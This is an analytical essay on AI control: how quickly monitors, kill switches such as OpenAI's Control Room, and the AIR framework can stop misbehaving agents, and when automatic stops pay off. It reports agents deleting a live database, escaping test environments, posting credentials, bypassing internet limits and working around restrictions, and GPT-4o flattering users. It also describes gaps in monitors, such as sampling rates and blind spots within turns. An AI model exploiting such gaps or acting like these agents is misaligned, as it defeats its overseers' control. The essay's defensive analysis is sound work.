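Simulated incidents leave out interruptions, shift changes and unfamiliar networks. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) examined 95,522 real incidents in Microsoft's records. It matched 89 organisations that had adopted the company's AI assistant with 88 similar ones that had not, then compared how each group's resolution times changed over the same period. There was no clear difference in the first two months after adoption, but in the third month adopters resolved incidents in about 30% less time than the comparison group's trend would predict.

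The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Other versions of the analysis gave estimates between 23% and 34%, several of which narrowly missed significance. Bono and colleagues warn that they can't separate the assistant's effect from other changes. A company may buy the assistant because its security team just got a bigger budget, and the companies that expect to benefit most are the most likely to buy it.

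The study measured time from when an analyst opened an incident, so it leaves out the time before detection and the time an alert waits in the queue. It also excluded incidents that took more than 12 hours to resolve. That is reasonable for measuring analysts' productivity, but it removes the long incidents that probably do much of the harm. Adopters had averaged 58 minutes per incident beforehand, so a 30% reduction saves about 17 minutes.

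*Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that used other measures in 378 adopting organisations, found that adopters classified alerts about possible data loss 18% faster and were 68% less likely to reopen an incident. The lower reopening rate suggests that they were not getting faster by closing cases carelessly. Adopters also had 23% fewer alerts per incident, which may mean that analysts were stopping attacks before they spread. That would be the closest these studies come to evidence of reduced damage, but the drop could also reflect how security software groups its alerts. Several of the results lost statistical significance when the researchers changed the analysis, and the same doubts about who adopts the assistant apply.

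The most recent study, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), comes from a university security centre where two researchers worked as analysts and built an AI assistant for their colleagues. It examined 108 real cases that six analysts had put through the assistant, and estimated that the most frequent users saved 30–50% of their time per case. However, the study had no control group, and it relied on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work takes them by hand. The Microsoft novices got estimates of this kind badly wrong.

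The trials and field studies make it fairly likely that AI assistance speeds up an analyst's work, often by a quarter or more. None of them measured how much data attackers stole, how many machines they damaged or how much money the victims lost. IBM did estimate losses, but its study design can't establish what caused the difference.

### Attackers have become faster too

A faster response helps only if it comes before the damage. CrowdStrike and Mandiant, which sell security services, publish yearly figures on how intruders behave. Both have a commercial interest in making attackers look dangerous, but they see many more intrusions than most researchers do.

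CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they entered to another (the "breakout" time). The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike says the average was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. Attackers thus became about 19 minutes faster in a year, slightly more than the 17 minutes that Microsoft's assistant appears to save. An adopter that used to need 58 minutes would now need about 40, and would still finish about 11 minutes after the average breakout. This comparison is rough, because many alerts have nothing to do with criminals and a responder may contain an attack well before closing the case. It also understates defenders' response times, because Microsoft starts timing only when somebody opens the incident.

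Some attacks leave enough time for an analyst to respond. Criminals who specialise in breaking in often pass their access to another group. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a 2025 case in which about 70 minutes passed between the first infection and the second group's first hands-on activity. That group later destroyed backups and deployed ransomware. An analyst who opened an alert about the infection immediately and took 40 minutes to deal with it could have stopped the attack before the second group began. But the early signs of such attacks look minor, and organisations that watch mainly for serious damage may have no alert for them.

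Other intruders go unnoticed for days or weeks. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, reports that the median time an intruder spent in a network before being noticed (the dwell time) rose from 11 days to 14. Mandiant attributes much of the rise to intruders who stay hidden for long periods, often on devices at the edge of a network that do not send the usual data to security monitors. Better analysis of alerts would not help find intruders on devices that send no alerts. Saving 17 minutes after an analyst opens the case would shorten a 14-day window by less than 0.1%.

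It is therefore unclear whether defenders' gains keep pace with attackers. In the fastest attacks, an analyst has no time to read even a very good summary, so only automatic containment could come in time. In the slowest attacks, nearly all the time passes before the first alert.

### Why automatic braking works

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when sensors detect that the car is about to hit something. The best evidence on it comes from PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US road safety regulator NHTSA, run by the non-profit MITRE. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combines equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. About 2.1 million vehicles in those reports had been in a type of crash that one of the systems studied might have prevented.

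Researchers rarely know how far each car was driven or in what traffic, so they can't simply count crashes. PARTS deals with this by using a second type of crash as a yardstick, one that the system should not affect, such as being hit from behind. The estimated reduction is

E = 1 − (R₁ / C₁) / (R₀ / C₀)

where R is the number of crashes the system is meant to prevent and C the number of yardstick crashes. The subscript 1 stands for cars with the system and 0 for cars without it. If cars without it run into the car ahead 100 times for every 100 yardstick crashes, and cars with it do so 51 times, the reduction is 49%.

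PARTS found a similar reduction. Cars with automatic braking had 49.1% fewer crashes in which they hit the vehicle in front, and 55.3% fewer where someone suffered a moderate or worse injury. The overall reduction grew from 44% to 53% with newer versions. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) reports a similar reduction, up to 52% in newer models, from an earlier PARTS study of crashes of all severities.

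This study was observational, and newer cars differ from older ones in other ways. The PARTS data also show only whether the factory installed the system, not whether it was on during the crash. Drivers who had turned it off count as having it, which probably makes the estimate too low. All the cars with automatic braking also had a collision warning, so the 49% is their combined effect. Even with these limitations, the effect is large, and PARTS measured crashes and injuries directly, while most of the security studies measured time.

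Emergency braking is unusually well suited to automation. The hazard is well defined, because sensors can measure the distance to the car ahead and how fast it is shrinking. The safe action is also known, because braking hard is nearly always right when a collision is about to happen. The decision takes under a second, which is often less time than a distracted driver needs to look up.

PARTS's other results suggest that the effectiveness of automatic braking depends heavily on how clearly the hazard is defined. Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists uses the same brakes and has about as little time to act, but it cut the relevant crashes by only 8.5%. This is probably because a person is harder to recognise than the back of a car, may step out from behind a parked van, and may stop at the kerb instead of crossing.

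Lane systems that steer as well as warn may prevent more crashes than those that only warn. Cars that only warned the driver about leaving the lane had no significant reduction in crashes where a single vehicle ran off the road, while cars that also steered back had 5.3% fewer. This is weak evidence because the difference is small and the two groups contained different cars, but a warning does depend on the driver reacting in time.

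### Which of these conditions AI incidents meet

Incidents from the public record differ widely on the same three conditions:

| Situation | Is the hazard well defined? | Is the safe action known? | Must the decision come within a second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car about to hit the car ahead | Yes | Yes, brake | Yes |
| Replit's agent about to delete a live database | Yes | Yes, block the command | Yes |
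| OpenAI's test agents scanning the network on 27 June | No, hacking was part of the task | Partly, a pause was possible but would not have fixed the cause | No, the breach came two weeks later |
| GPT-4o flattering its users | No | Yes, return to the old version | No |

The database deletion is the case most similar to braking. A company can list in advance the commands that an agent must never run on live data. Software can recognise these commands, and blocking one usually causes no more than a short delay. The same is true of an agent's attempt to send a whole customer database to an outside server. It is reasonable to expect automation to prevent much of the harm from actions like these, though nobody has measured its effect on AI incidents as PARTS did for crashes.

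In the other two AI cases, people had days or weeks to act, and the hard part was recognising the problem. The university study shows why this is hard for software. Analysts kept at least part of the assistant's text in 91% of cases but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. They deleted its recommended action in 34 of the 108 cases, in two of them because someone had already taken it. Banstola and colleagues traced many of the disagreements to a single type of alert about a tool that disguises where network traffic is going. The assistant labelled these alerts uncertain, while the analysts knew that students at the university often use such tools for ordinary purposes. If the assistant had been able to act without approval, it could have taken unnecessary action in many of the cases, though the analysts may have been wrong about some of them.

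AI incidents also differ from braking because the source of the harm may adapt to get around the safeguard. OpenAI's agents soon got back onto the internet after the July repair, so an automatic stop that works once may not work the next time.

Companies that run large numbers of agents could gather much better evidence than they have on whether faster responses reduce harm. In a test environment where mistakes do no lasting damage, they could choose agents at random to be paused automatically, and have a person review alerts about the rest. They could then compare the two groups on response time, wrong changes, leaked files and needless interruptions.

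## How fast can software stop an AI system?

Software can interrupt an agent's work at several points. The model produces text, other software turns some of that text into commands, and the commands reach a database or an email account that checks whether the agent has permission to use it. How fast software can stop the agent depends largely on where it intervenes.

### Where a stop can act

Before a tool carries out an agent's command, a check can compare the command with a set of rules, then allow it, block it or hold it until a person approves. The check stops any harmful command that it recognises before the command can do damage. But it examines one command at a time, and *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) notes that a series of steps can do damage even when each looks harmless. OpenAI has therefore added a monitor for long tasks that reads the whole sequence of an agent's actions. According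 to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

Limits on rate or spending reduce the harm done per minute but don't shorten the harm window. If the company had limited the misbehaving database agent to ten changes a minute, the agent would have made 1,410 harmful changes in 141 minutes instead of 14,100, even if nobody had noticed any sooner. A limit works without detection, so it is a useful backstop for unforeseen failures. However, it does little when a single action causes all the damage, and it slows legitimate work as much as harmful work.

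A monitor that only raises alerts cannot stop an AI system by itself. A person has to act on the alert, or the alert has to trigger one of the other mechanisms directly.

Withdrawing credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, cuts the agent off from the systems it is using. This works even if the agent keeps running, because the database or email account rejects its requests. But responders can only withdraw the access they know about, and some digital keys stay valid until they expire. The "kill switches" that security vendors sell for companies' agents rely largely on this method. They typically keep a list of the agents in use and let staff revoke an agent's access with one command. The claim that this stops an agent instantly comes from the vendors themselves, and a buyer should ask what happens to keys that the product does not manage.

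The remaining option is to cut off the model's output to the agent, which then cannot choose its next action. OpenAI's Control Room works this way, and the company has explained its design in some detail.

### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI announced Control Room on 9 November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents it as a central system that tracks every research job that uses a model, whether to train a model, test one or process data, and can stop any of them. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, sets out how it works:

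1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code requests a unique identifier from Control Room.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission, and produces output only if it does.
4. To stop the job, a monitor or a member of staff sends Control Room a stop order with the job's identifier.
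5. Control Room records the job as terminated, and the engine refuses its later requests.

The refusal covers every model and engine a job uses, even if it uses several of each, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. A monitor can send the stop order itself, so the response can be fully automated.

Jobs in which a model acts as an agent also need an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of the work. Aviation and nuclear power also use safety cases, but approval may mean less for AI. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published six weeks before Control Room, OpenAI called safety cases an ideal it was still working towards and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

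OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because many teams write research code and change it often, so a stop built into each job would depend on every team maintaining it. There are fewer engines, and they are more uniform. A stop in the engine also doesn't depend on the job's code to carry out an instruction, which matters if an agent can tamper with that code.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from the permission check. Research jobs send so many requests that the system caches permissions, storing a recent answer and reusing it for a short time. After a stop order arrives, a job can keep receiving output until its stored permission expires. The delay is longest when the job got permission just before the order, so many stops should take less than 35 seconds. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

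Control Room is also fail-closed, meaning that if it breaks down, the engines refuse all requests until it is working again. In a fail-open design, jobs would continue unsupervised during an outage, so an attacker or a misbehaving agent could escape control by taking the service down. With a fail-closed design, an agent that did this would lose access to its own model. The drawback is that a fault in Control Room also stops harmless research. A research laboratory can tolerate that more easily than a hospital whose staff rely on an AI system to treat patients.

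The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the fail-closed mode was working for research on the most advanced models and would reach the remaining research within days, though some reports of the launch gave the impression that it already covered everything. OpenAI also checks continually for models started outside the system. A central record of running jobs should make it easier to find every copy of a model than it was in July, when one saved version turned up days after the others had been shut down.

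### What the 35 seconds leave out

OpenAI measures the time from when Control Room receives the order to stop a job until the job can make no further progress, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. This stop latency excludes the time spent detecting a problem and deciding to stop the job.

"No further progress" also needs a qualification, because Control Room cuts off the model's output but, as CIOL points out, the job's other code may keep running. Suppose an agent writes a short program that copies a large folder to another server, and starts it a minute before the stop. The program is ordinary software and can finish copying without the model. Responders would have to shut down the machine it runs on, block the connection or withdraw the credentials it uses to end it. The stop also doesn't reverse anything the agent has already done, and accounts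 it has created continue to work until somebody finds them.

The figure covers research only. OpenAI's public products run on separate, more centralised infrastructure, and Raj reports that the company already had ways to take models down there. Replacing a public model with a working version is a different task from taking it down, and it took about a day in the GPT-4o incident.

There is little evidence yet of how Control Room performs in practice. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not released independent test results or said how many jobs it has stopped this way or how many stops were false. The explanation of the caching delay makes the 35 seconds credible as a design limit. It is less clear how reliably a stop order gets through when several systems are failing at once, though OpenAI says it built Control Room for that situation.

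### An hour before the stop

OpenAI has also published time limits for the stages before the stop order. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within the next 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity.

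| Stage | OpenAI's figure | Share of the total | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 min | 49.5% | Target |
| Verification by staff | Up to 30 min | 49.5% | Target |
| End of model output | Up to 35 s | 1% | Stated maximum |

If each stage takes as long as OpenAI allows, the whole sequence lasts 60 minutes and 35 seconds, and the stop takes up about 1% of that. An agent making 100 harmful changes a minute would make about 6,060 in total, but only 58 of them during the stop. OpenAI's work on reducing the 35 seconds to zero would therefore save very little time unless the earlier stages also became much shorter. In the July attack, working credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes after the first leak, before the alert would have been due.

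The two half-hours are targets, and OpenAI has not published how often it meets them. The harm window could also be longer than an hour, because the alert target counts from when monitoring detects the activity, which may be some time after it began.

The added time depends on how often the monitors read an agent's work. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of automated checks, followed by a human response. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the layer that uses the least computing power consists of activation probes, small detectors that look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run its own code to test the evidence.

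The most advanced training runs and the company's own coding agents skip the probes, and all their activity goes to the reviewer, which reads it at the end of each turn or when an agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. A turn can be long, so harmful behaviour near its start could go unread by any monitor for a good while. OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes. Even then, the worst case under the stated limits would be just over an hour and a half, because up to half an hour could pass before the clock starts on the alert target.

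An incident in September 2026 suggests that the alert and the first human response can be much faster than this. A research model got onto the internet during training and reached a chatbot outside the company. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person was reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but didn't. NDTV reports that staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, and that OpenAI said the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

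If a stop order had reached Control Room as soon as the reviewer opened the alert, the harm window would have been under 19 minutes. Control Room, which was not announced until November, may well prevent this particular failure from recurring. But OpenAI's account suggests that much of the delay was decision time. Staff who expect software to stop a dangerous run may assume that a run is safe because it is still going. A faster stop mechanism does not remove that confusion, because somebody or something still has to give the order.

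When OpenAI replayed the recorded July activity to its expanded monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, according to Business Today. That is in line with the alert target, although OpenAI had already used the incident to improve those monitors.

### Building the response into the agent

Control Room stops a job from the outside, while an experimental system called AIR (Agent Incident Response) builds the response into the agent's own routine. Developers write its rules in a simple format. Each rule names the tool that triggers it, describes in ordinary language what counts as an incident, and gives the remedy. In one example, an agent that has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder must delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files are exposed there.

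After each step, AIR selects the rules that apply to the tool the agent just used, and the agent checks the current situation against them. If the agent finds an incident, it contains the damage, repairs what it can and abandons its original task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on agents that all used OpenAI's GPT-5 model. One wrote and ran code, another handled objects in a simulated home, and another used a web browser. The researchers gave them 1,210 risky tasks, such as deleting sensitive files or putting a fork in a microwave. The agents refused or failed many of the tasks, so the table reports success only for tasks that led to an incident.

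| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Repaired, where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of 122 (100%) |
| Household | 250 | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 of 143 (94%) |
| Browser | 210 | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 of 47 (91%) |

The researchers measured three latencies. Check time runs from when a rule is triggered until AIR determines that an incident has happened. Response time is how long the agent takes to contain and repair the damage. Eradication time is how long it takes to write a new rule.

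| Agent | Check | Response | Eradication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 6.9 s | 10.5 s | 49.3 s |
| Household | 8.6 s | 22.2 s | 94.0 s |
| Browser | 11.7 s | 25.9 s | 36.3 s |

Checking and repairing together took between 17 and 38 seconds. There is no separate decision time, because the rule specifies in advance what the agent should do.

Xiao and colleagues warn against comparing these times with company-level figures for security breaches, such as the 14-day median that Mandiant reports for how long an intruder stays in a network. Those figures cover entire breaches, including the time before anyone suspects anything, and often run to days or months. AIR's timing starts after a single step by an agent, when a rule for that kind of step is already in place. If no rule covers the problem, AIR may never detect it, and the average check time would not reflect the failure. The same objection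 applies to comparing AIR's 17 to 38 seconds with OpenAI's hour, which includes a human investigation.

The researchers achieved these high success rates with rules they wrote from the risk descriptions in the same task collections they used for testing. A company would have to write its rules without knowing which incidents were coming. When GPT-5 wrote the rules from a few examples, detection fell to about 85% for the code agent, 89% for the browser agent and 96% for the household agent. AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, but a sample that small could easily miss a false alarm rate of 2% or 3%. The browser agent also completed only eight of its 35 safe tasks, so it may have had few chances to trigger a false alarm.

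Speed also made less difference than the latencies suggest. The paper treats 18 of the code agent's 25 incident types as impossible to repair, and these made up 445 of its 567 incidents, or 78%. For example, if an agent posts a sensitive file online, detecting this seven seconds later does not undo the exposure. For such incidents, AIR's main benefit is the new rule, which checks the next action of the same type before it runs.

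AIR also depends on the agent to judge its own behaviour. That seems reasonable when the agent makes a mistake, but much less so when it deliberately works around its restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Control Room suits that case better because it doesn't need the agent's cooperation. The two could be used together, with AIR repairing small errors and Control Room stopping the agent if it can't be trusted to repair them.

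### The cost of monitoring

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models it monitors, though the share varies a good deal between jobs. The monitoring requirements apply only to certain models and kinds of work, so the figure doesn't apply to all of the company's computing. OpenAI is paying for the monitoring itself rather than charging for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

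AIR slows down safe tasks. Household tasks took 40 seconds with it and 27 without, an increase of 44%, and browser tasks took 40% longer. Xiao and colleagues suggest running smaller, faster models alongside the agent, so that it doesn't have to wait for each check. But the agent would then get further before an alarm, and some actions would go through that would have been stopped if it had waited.

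Spending more on monitoring does not guarantee that it will catch everything, and outside tests have found gaps in monitoring of this kind. Where OpenAI uses cheap probes, it runs them first and sends whatever they flag to the more expensive layers, along with a random 5% of the activity they pass. This is meant to limit both the cost and the risk of missing something. OpenAI can use the sample to discover what its probes miss, but any single harmful act that gets past them has only a one in 20 chance of being sampled.

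Checking less often would also save computing, but it would lengthen detection time. If a monitor reads an agent's work every 30 minutes, harmful behaviour goes unread for 15 minutes on average. Hourly checks would raise that to 30 minutes, and the extra 15 minutes is about 25 times the delay OpenAI is trying to remove from Control Room.

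## When should a machine stop an AI system without asking?

An automatic stop saves time when an alert is right but interrupts harmless work when the alert is wrong. A short calculation shows when the time saved is worth the interruptions.

### The break-even point

Let p be the chance that the alert is right, h the harm per minute if it is right, t the minutes a person needs to check, and C the cost of a false stop. A company that waits suffers h·t of extra harm when the alert is right, so its expected loss is p·h·t. A company that stops the system and checks afterwards pays C when the alert is wrong, an expected loss of (1 − p)·C. Somebody has to check in both cases, so the cost of the check cancels out. Stopping first is better when

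p·h·t > (1 − p)·C

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C / (C + h·t)

Suppose a false stop costs $10,000, the harm is $2,000 a minute and the check takes 30 minutes. Waiting on a correct alert then costs $60,000, so the machine should stop the system without asking if the chance that the alert is correct is above 10,000 / 70,000, or about 14%. At that threshold, six of every seven stops would be mistakes, but the company would still break even because waiting on a correct alert costs six times as much as stopping on a wrong one.

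The threshold depends on how soon a person can check. If someone can check within two minutes, it rises to 71%. If nobody can check for eight hours, it falls to 1%. A company might therefore sensibly require approval for a stop during working hours but let software act alone at night, even with the same monitor and the same agent.

The formula also shows what a confidence threshold implies about harm. A company that demands 99% confidence before software may act is treating a false stop as 99 times as bad as the harm done during a check. That could be right for a server that a hospital relies on, but it is hard to defend for a test that staff can rerun tomorrow. Less confidence is needed when the software only recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas, Kalajdjieski and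 colleagues, 2024) describes software that recommends containment actions and leaves security analysts to carry them out. A wrong recommendation takes an analyst time to reject, whereas software acting on the same advice might lock an employee out of their account.

The calculation assumes that harm accumulates steadily, that a false stop is reversible at a known price and that the person who checks reaches the right answer. If the harm starts at $2,000 a minute but doubles every ten minutes, a half-hour wait costs about $202,000 and the threshold drops to 5%. Irreversible harm lowers it further. Let K be the cost of a permanent loss, such as a data leak, that would happen during the check and that an immediate stop would prevent. The threshold becomes

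C / (C + h·t + K)

With K at $930,000 and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold is 1%. But K belongs in the formula only if the stop would come before the agent has copied the data, because stopping it afterward wouldn't prevent that loss.

### When most alerts are wrong

A monitor can do very well in tests, and its alerts can still be right far less often than these thresholds require. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million runs, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless runs. Only 99 of its 10,098 alerts, or about 1%, are right.

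At the costs in the first example, stopping all the flagged runs would cost about $100 million in false stops and prevent about $6 million in harm. Catching the one remaining harmful run would make almost no difference. To reach the 14% threshold, the monitor would have to cut its false alarms from 1 in 100 harmless runs to about 1 in 1,700.

A second check may be an easier way to get there. If another monitor with the same error rates examines each flagged run, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's, about 98 harmful and 100 harmless runs remain. An alert that passes both checks is right about half the time, well above the threshold. This is a good reason to have an investigating model check an alert before software acts on it, provided the check takes only a minute or two. However, the two monitors' mistakes probably overlap. Both may read the same transcript, and a harmless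 security test that looks like an attack could mislead them both.

Real monitors can also miss much more than 1% of harmful behaviour. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed the attacks specially, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary failures. If the monitor in the example caught only half of the harmful runs, 0.5% of its alerts would be correct, and the other half of the harmful runs would trigger no alert for software to act on.

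The proportion of harmful runs matters even more, and it differs greatly between settings. In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's tens of thousands of test agents used the unauthorised message board. If 5% of agents are misbehaving, an alert from the same monitor is correct 84% of the time. An alert that a company should doubt in a customer service tool might therefore justify an immediate stop in an evaluation where agents have recently broken out.

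A company can also lower the threshold by reducing the cost of a stop. OpenAI's monitor for long tasks pauses only one session, and the user can inspect the agent's actions, IT Brief New Zealand reports. If a pause costs the user $20 worth of time and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold is 0.03%, so an alert with a 1% chance of being right justifies a pause. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account, according to Axios. However, the formula leaves out the risk that frequent pauses for false alerts will lead people to approve everything.

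### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI takes a middle course, under which staff should pause an activity unless they can dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. It requires the monitoring behind this rule when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack, use tools in training or evaluations. For Astra, a newer model with potentially critical hacking abilities, OpenAI requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

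The important part of the rule is that doubt leads to a pause, whereas on 27 June responders let the run continue.

This comparison of the possible policies' costs uses 100 severe alerts and the same prices as before. It assumes that staff clear 80% of the false alerts within half an hour and never clear a correct one by mistake. For a policy of waiting until staff are certain, it assumes that staff take 334 minutes to act on a correct alert, the time OpenAI took to begin stopping runs on 19 July, and that false alerts lead to no stops.

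| Policy | Cost if 10 alerts are right | Cost if 20 alerts are right |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once, then check | $900,000 | $800,000 |
| Check for 30 minutes, then pause unless cleared | $780,000 | $1,360,000 |
| Let the system run until staff are certain | $6,680,000 | $13,360,000 |

The 30-minute rule does much better than waiting for certainty in both cases. It does better than an immediate stop only if fewer than about 12% of severe alerts are correct. OpenAI has not published the percentage of severe alerts that are correct, so it is unclear whether 30 minutes is too long. The figure could easily be above 12%, because these alerts have already passed through several layers of checks.

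A uniform half hour also doesn't account for how much the cost of a stop varies. Rerunning a small evaluation might cost $500, which would put the threshold below 1% and favour pausing it immediately. Interrupting the training of a major model costs much more. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It says its wider security work caused "great cost and delays". Staff who know a pause may be expensive have a reason to judge an alert false, and the rule relies on them to apply it honestly.

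They can also be wrong without any such motive. After the September incident, OpenAI found that reviewers had misread some alerts about agents trying to reach outside services. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, reviewers sometimes assumed an agent had failed to get out because it had not obtained the information it was looking for, even though it had sent requests to the outside. A reviewer making that mistake could clear a correct alert in good faith and well within 30 minutes.

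OpenAI's new rule also leaves unclear what counts as a false alert. Responders correctly traced the scanning on 27 June to a hacking evaluation. If such an explanation makes an alert false, the rule would have allowed the run to continue, but if an alert is false only when no agent has left its permitted environment, staff should have paused the run. The rule would be easier to apply if it stated what staff must establish before treating an alert as false.

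The September incident came a month after OpenAI published the rule, and staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run. If the alert was in the most severe category, they exceeded the limit by about two hours. If it was not, the monitoring had underrated the severity of a model reaching the live internet during training. Mediafax reports that OpenAI found other cases that the monitoring had rated less severely than expected.

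The direct harm was probably slight. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that, after a successful test question, the agent sent 18 more questions to a public chatbot. Yet OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models and decided never to resume training the model involved. This makes more sense as a response to the model reaching the internet, which OpenAI had assumed in its safety case was impossible, than as a response to the 18 questions themselves. The harm rate in the formula therefore has to include what a system might do next if a basic assumption about it is wrong, and nobody can estimate that reliably.

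### Removing the person

An alert may also go unanswered. According to its technical report on the July attack, OpenAI is building software to end evaluations if the people paged do not respond within a short time. This fits the calculation, because after an unanswered page t could be anything from a few minutes to a whole weekend, and a long wait favours stopping. Evaluations are a good place to begin automatic stopping because staff can usually run them again.

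Staff would still decide when they are available. In the longer term, OpenAI plans tiered responses, with the end goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe issues. The technical report outlines a similar scale for training runs, with separate thresholds for containing a problem immediately, correcting it during training and correcting it before the next run.

OpenAI repeated the plan in a letter to two House Democrats, telling them its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to a Reuters report carried in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) says the letter was sent on 2 September, but a reply from one of the recipients, Casar (2026), dates it to 31 August. The Next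 Web adds that people still made the shutdown decision at the time.

Control Room now lets a monitoring system trigger a stop, but OpenAI has not said which alerts lead to one without a person's agreement, or how confident the monitor must be.

Automatic shutdown also depends on the monitor being connected. Casar complained that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests. The automatic stop can also fail when the monitor works, as it did in the September run. A company that relies on such a stop needs to test the whole sequence regularly, from a simulated alert to the job being stopped.

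### Outages that automation caused

A false stop can do much more harm than losing the work it interrupts. On 4 March 2026, requests to several OpenAI models failed or slowed down for about 30 minutes. OpenAI's post-mortem (2026) explains that a circuit breaker, a safety mechanism that halts an operation when something looks wrong, had paused part of the system that assigns computers to models. During the pause, other software kept queuing changes based on increasingly outdated information. When the circuit breaker was released, the changes all ran at once and put many of the programs that serve models out of action. Engineers had to reassign the computers by hand.

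The trouble came from the restart, with no reported damage from the pause. A company that automates stops therefore has to decide what happens to work that builds up during a pause. OpenAI's remedies include preventing queued actions from running in large batches after a long pause.

Amazon's cloud service had a longer failure on 20 October 2025. Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to software that automatically updates the network addresses of a database service. One copy of the software was running late and wrote an old set of addresses over a newer one. A clean-up process then deleted the old set, which left the service with no addresses. The automation could not repair this, so staff had to intervene.

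A later stage of the same outage was closer to a false stop. Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic across many servers, automatically remove servers that fail health checks. New servers alternately failed and passed these checks because their network settings had not finished loading, so the software removed working capacity. Connection errors cleared after engineers turned off the automatic removal. Amazon then decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove this way.

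Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025), its chief executive, Matthew Prince, writes that a database change doubled the size of a file used to recognise bots. Cloudflare's systems automatically sent the file across its network, and software that could not handle the larger file crashed. An older version of the software instead gave every visitor a score that marked them as a bot. Customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots therefore turned away real people, an example of many false stops happening at once. Most traffic was flowing normally again after about three hours.

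These outages show that one fault can cause many false stops at once. The break-even formula treats each alert separately, but a faulty update to a monitor might flag every agent in a company within a minute. If the agents handle payments or hospital bookings, stopping all of them together does much more harm than stopping one of them many times. The outages do not show that automation does more harm than good. Successful automatic failovers rarely lead to a public post-mortem, and Cloudflare's remedies included more switches for turning off faulty features across its network.

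Amazon's remedy suggests a sensible limit, which is to let software stop a small proportion of a company's agents by itself but require a person's approval to stop more. But a real incident can also involve many agents, and a limit of 100 stops would have been of little use against the 700 that attacked Hugging Face. In a research laboratory, where stopping many agents by mistake mainly delays experiments, having no limit may be better.

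### What stock markets have learned

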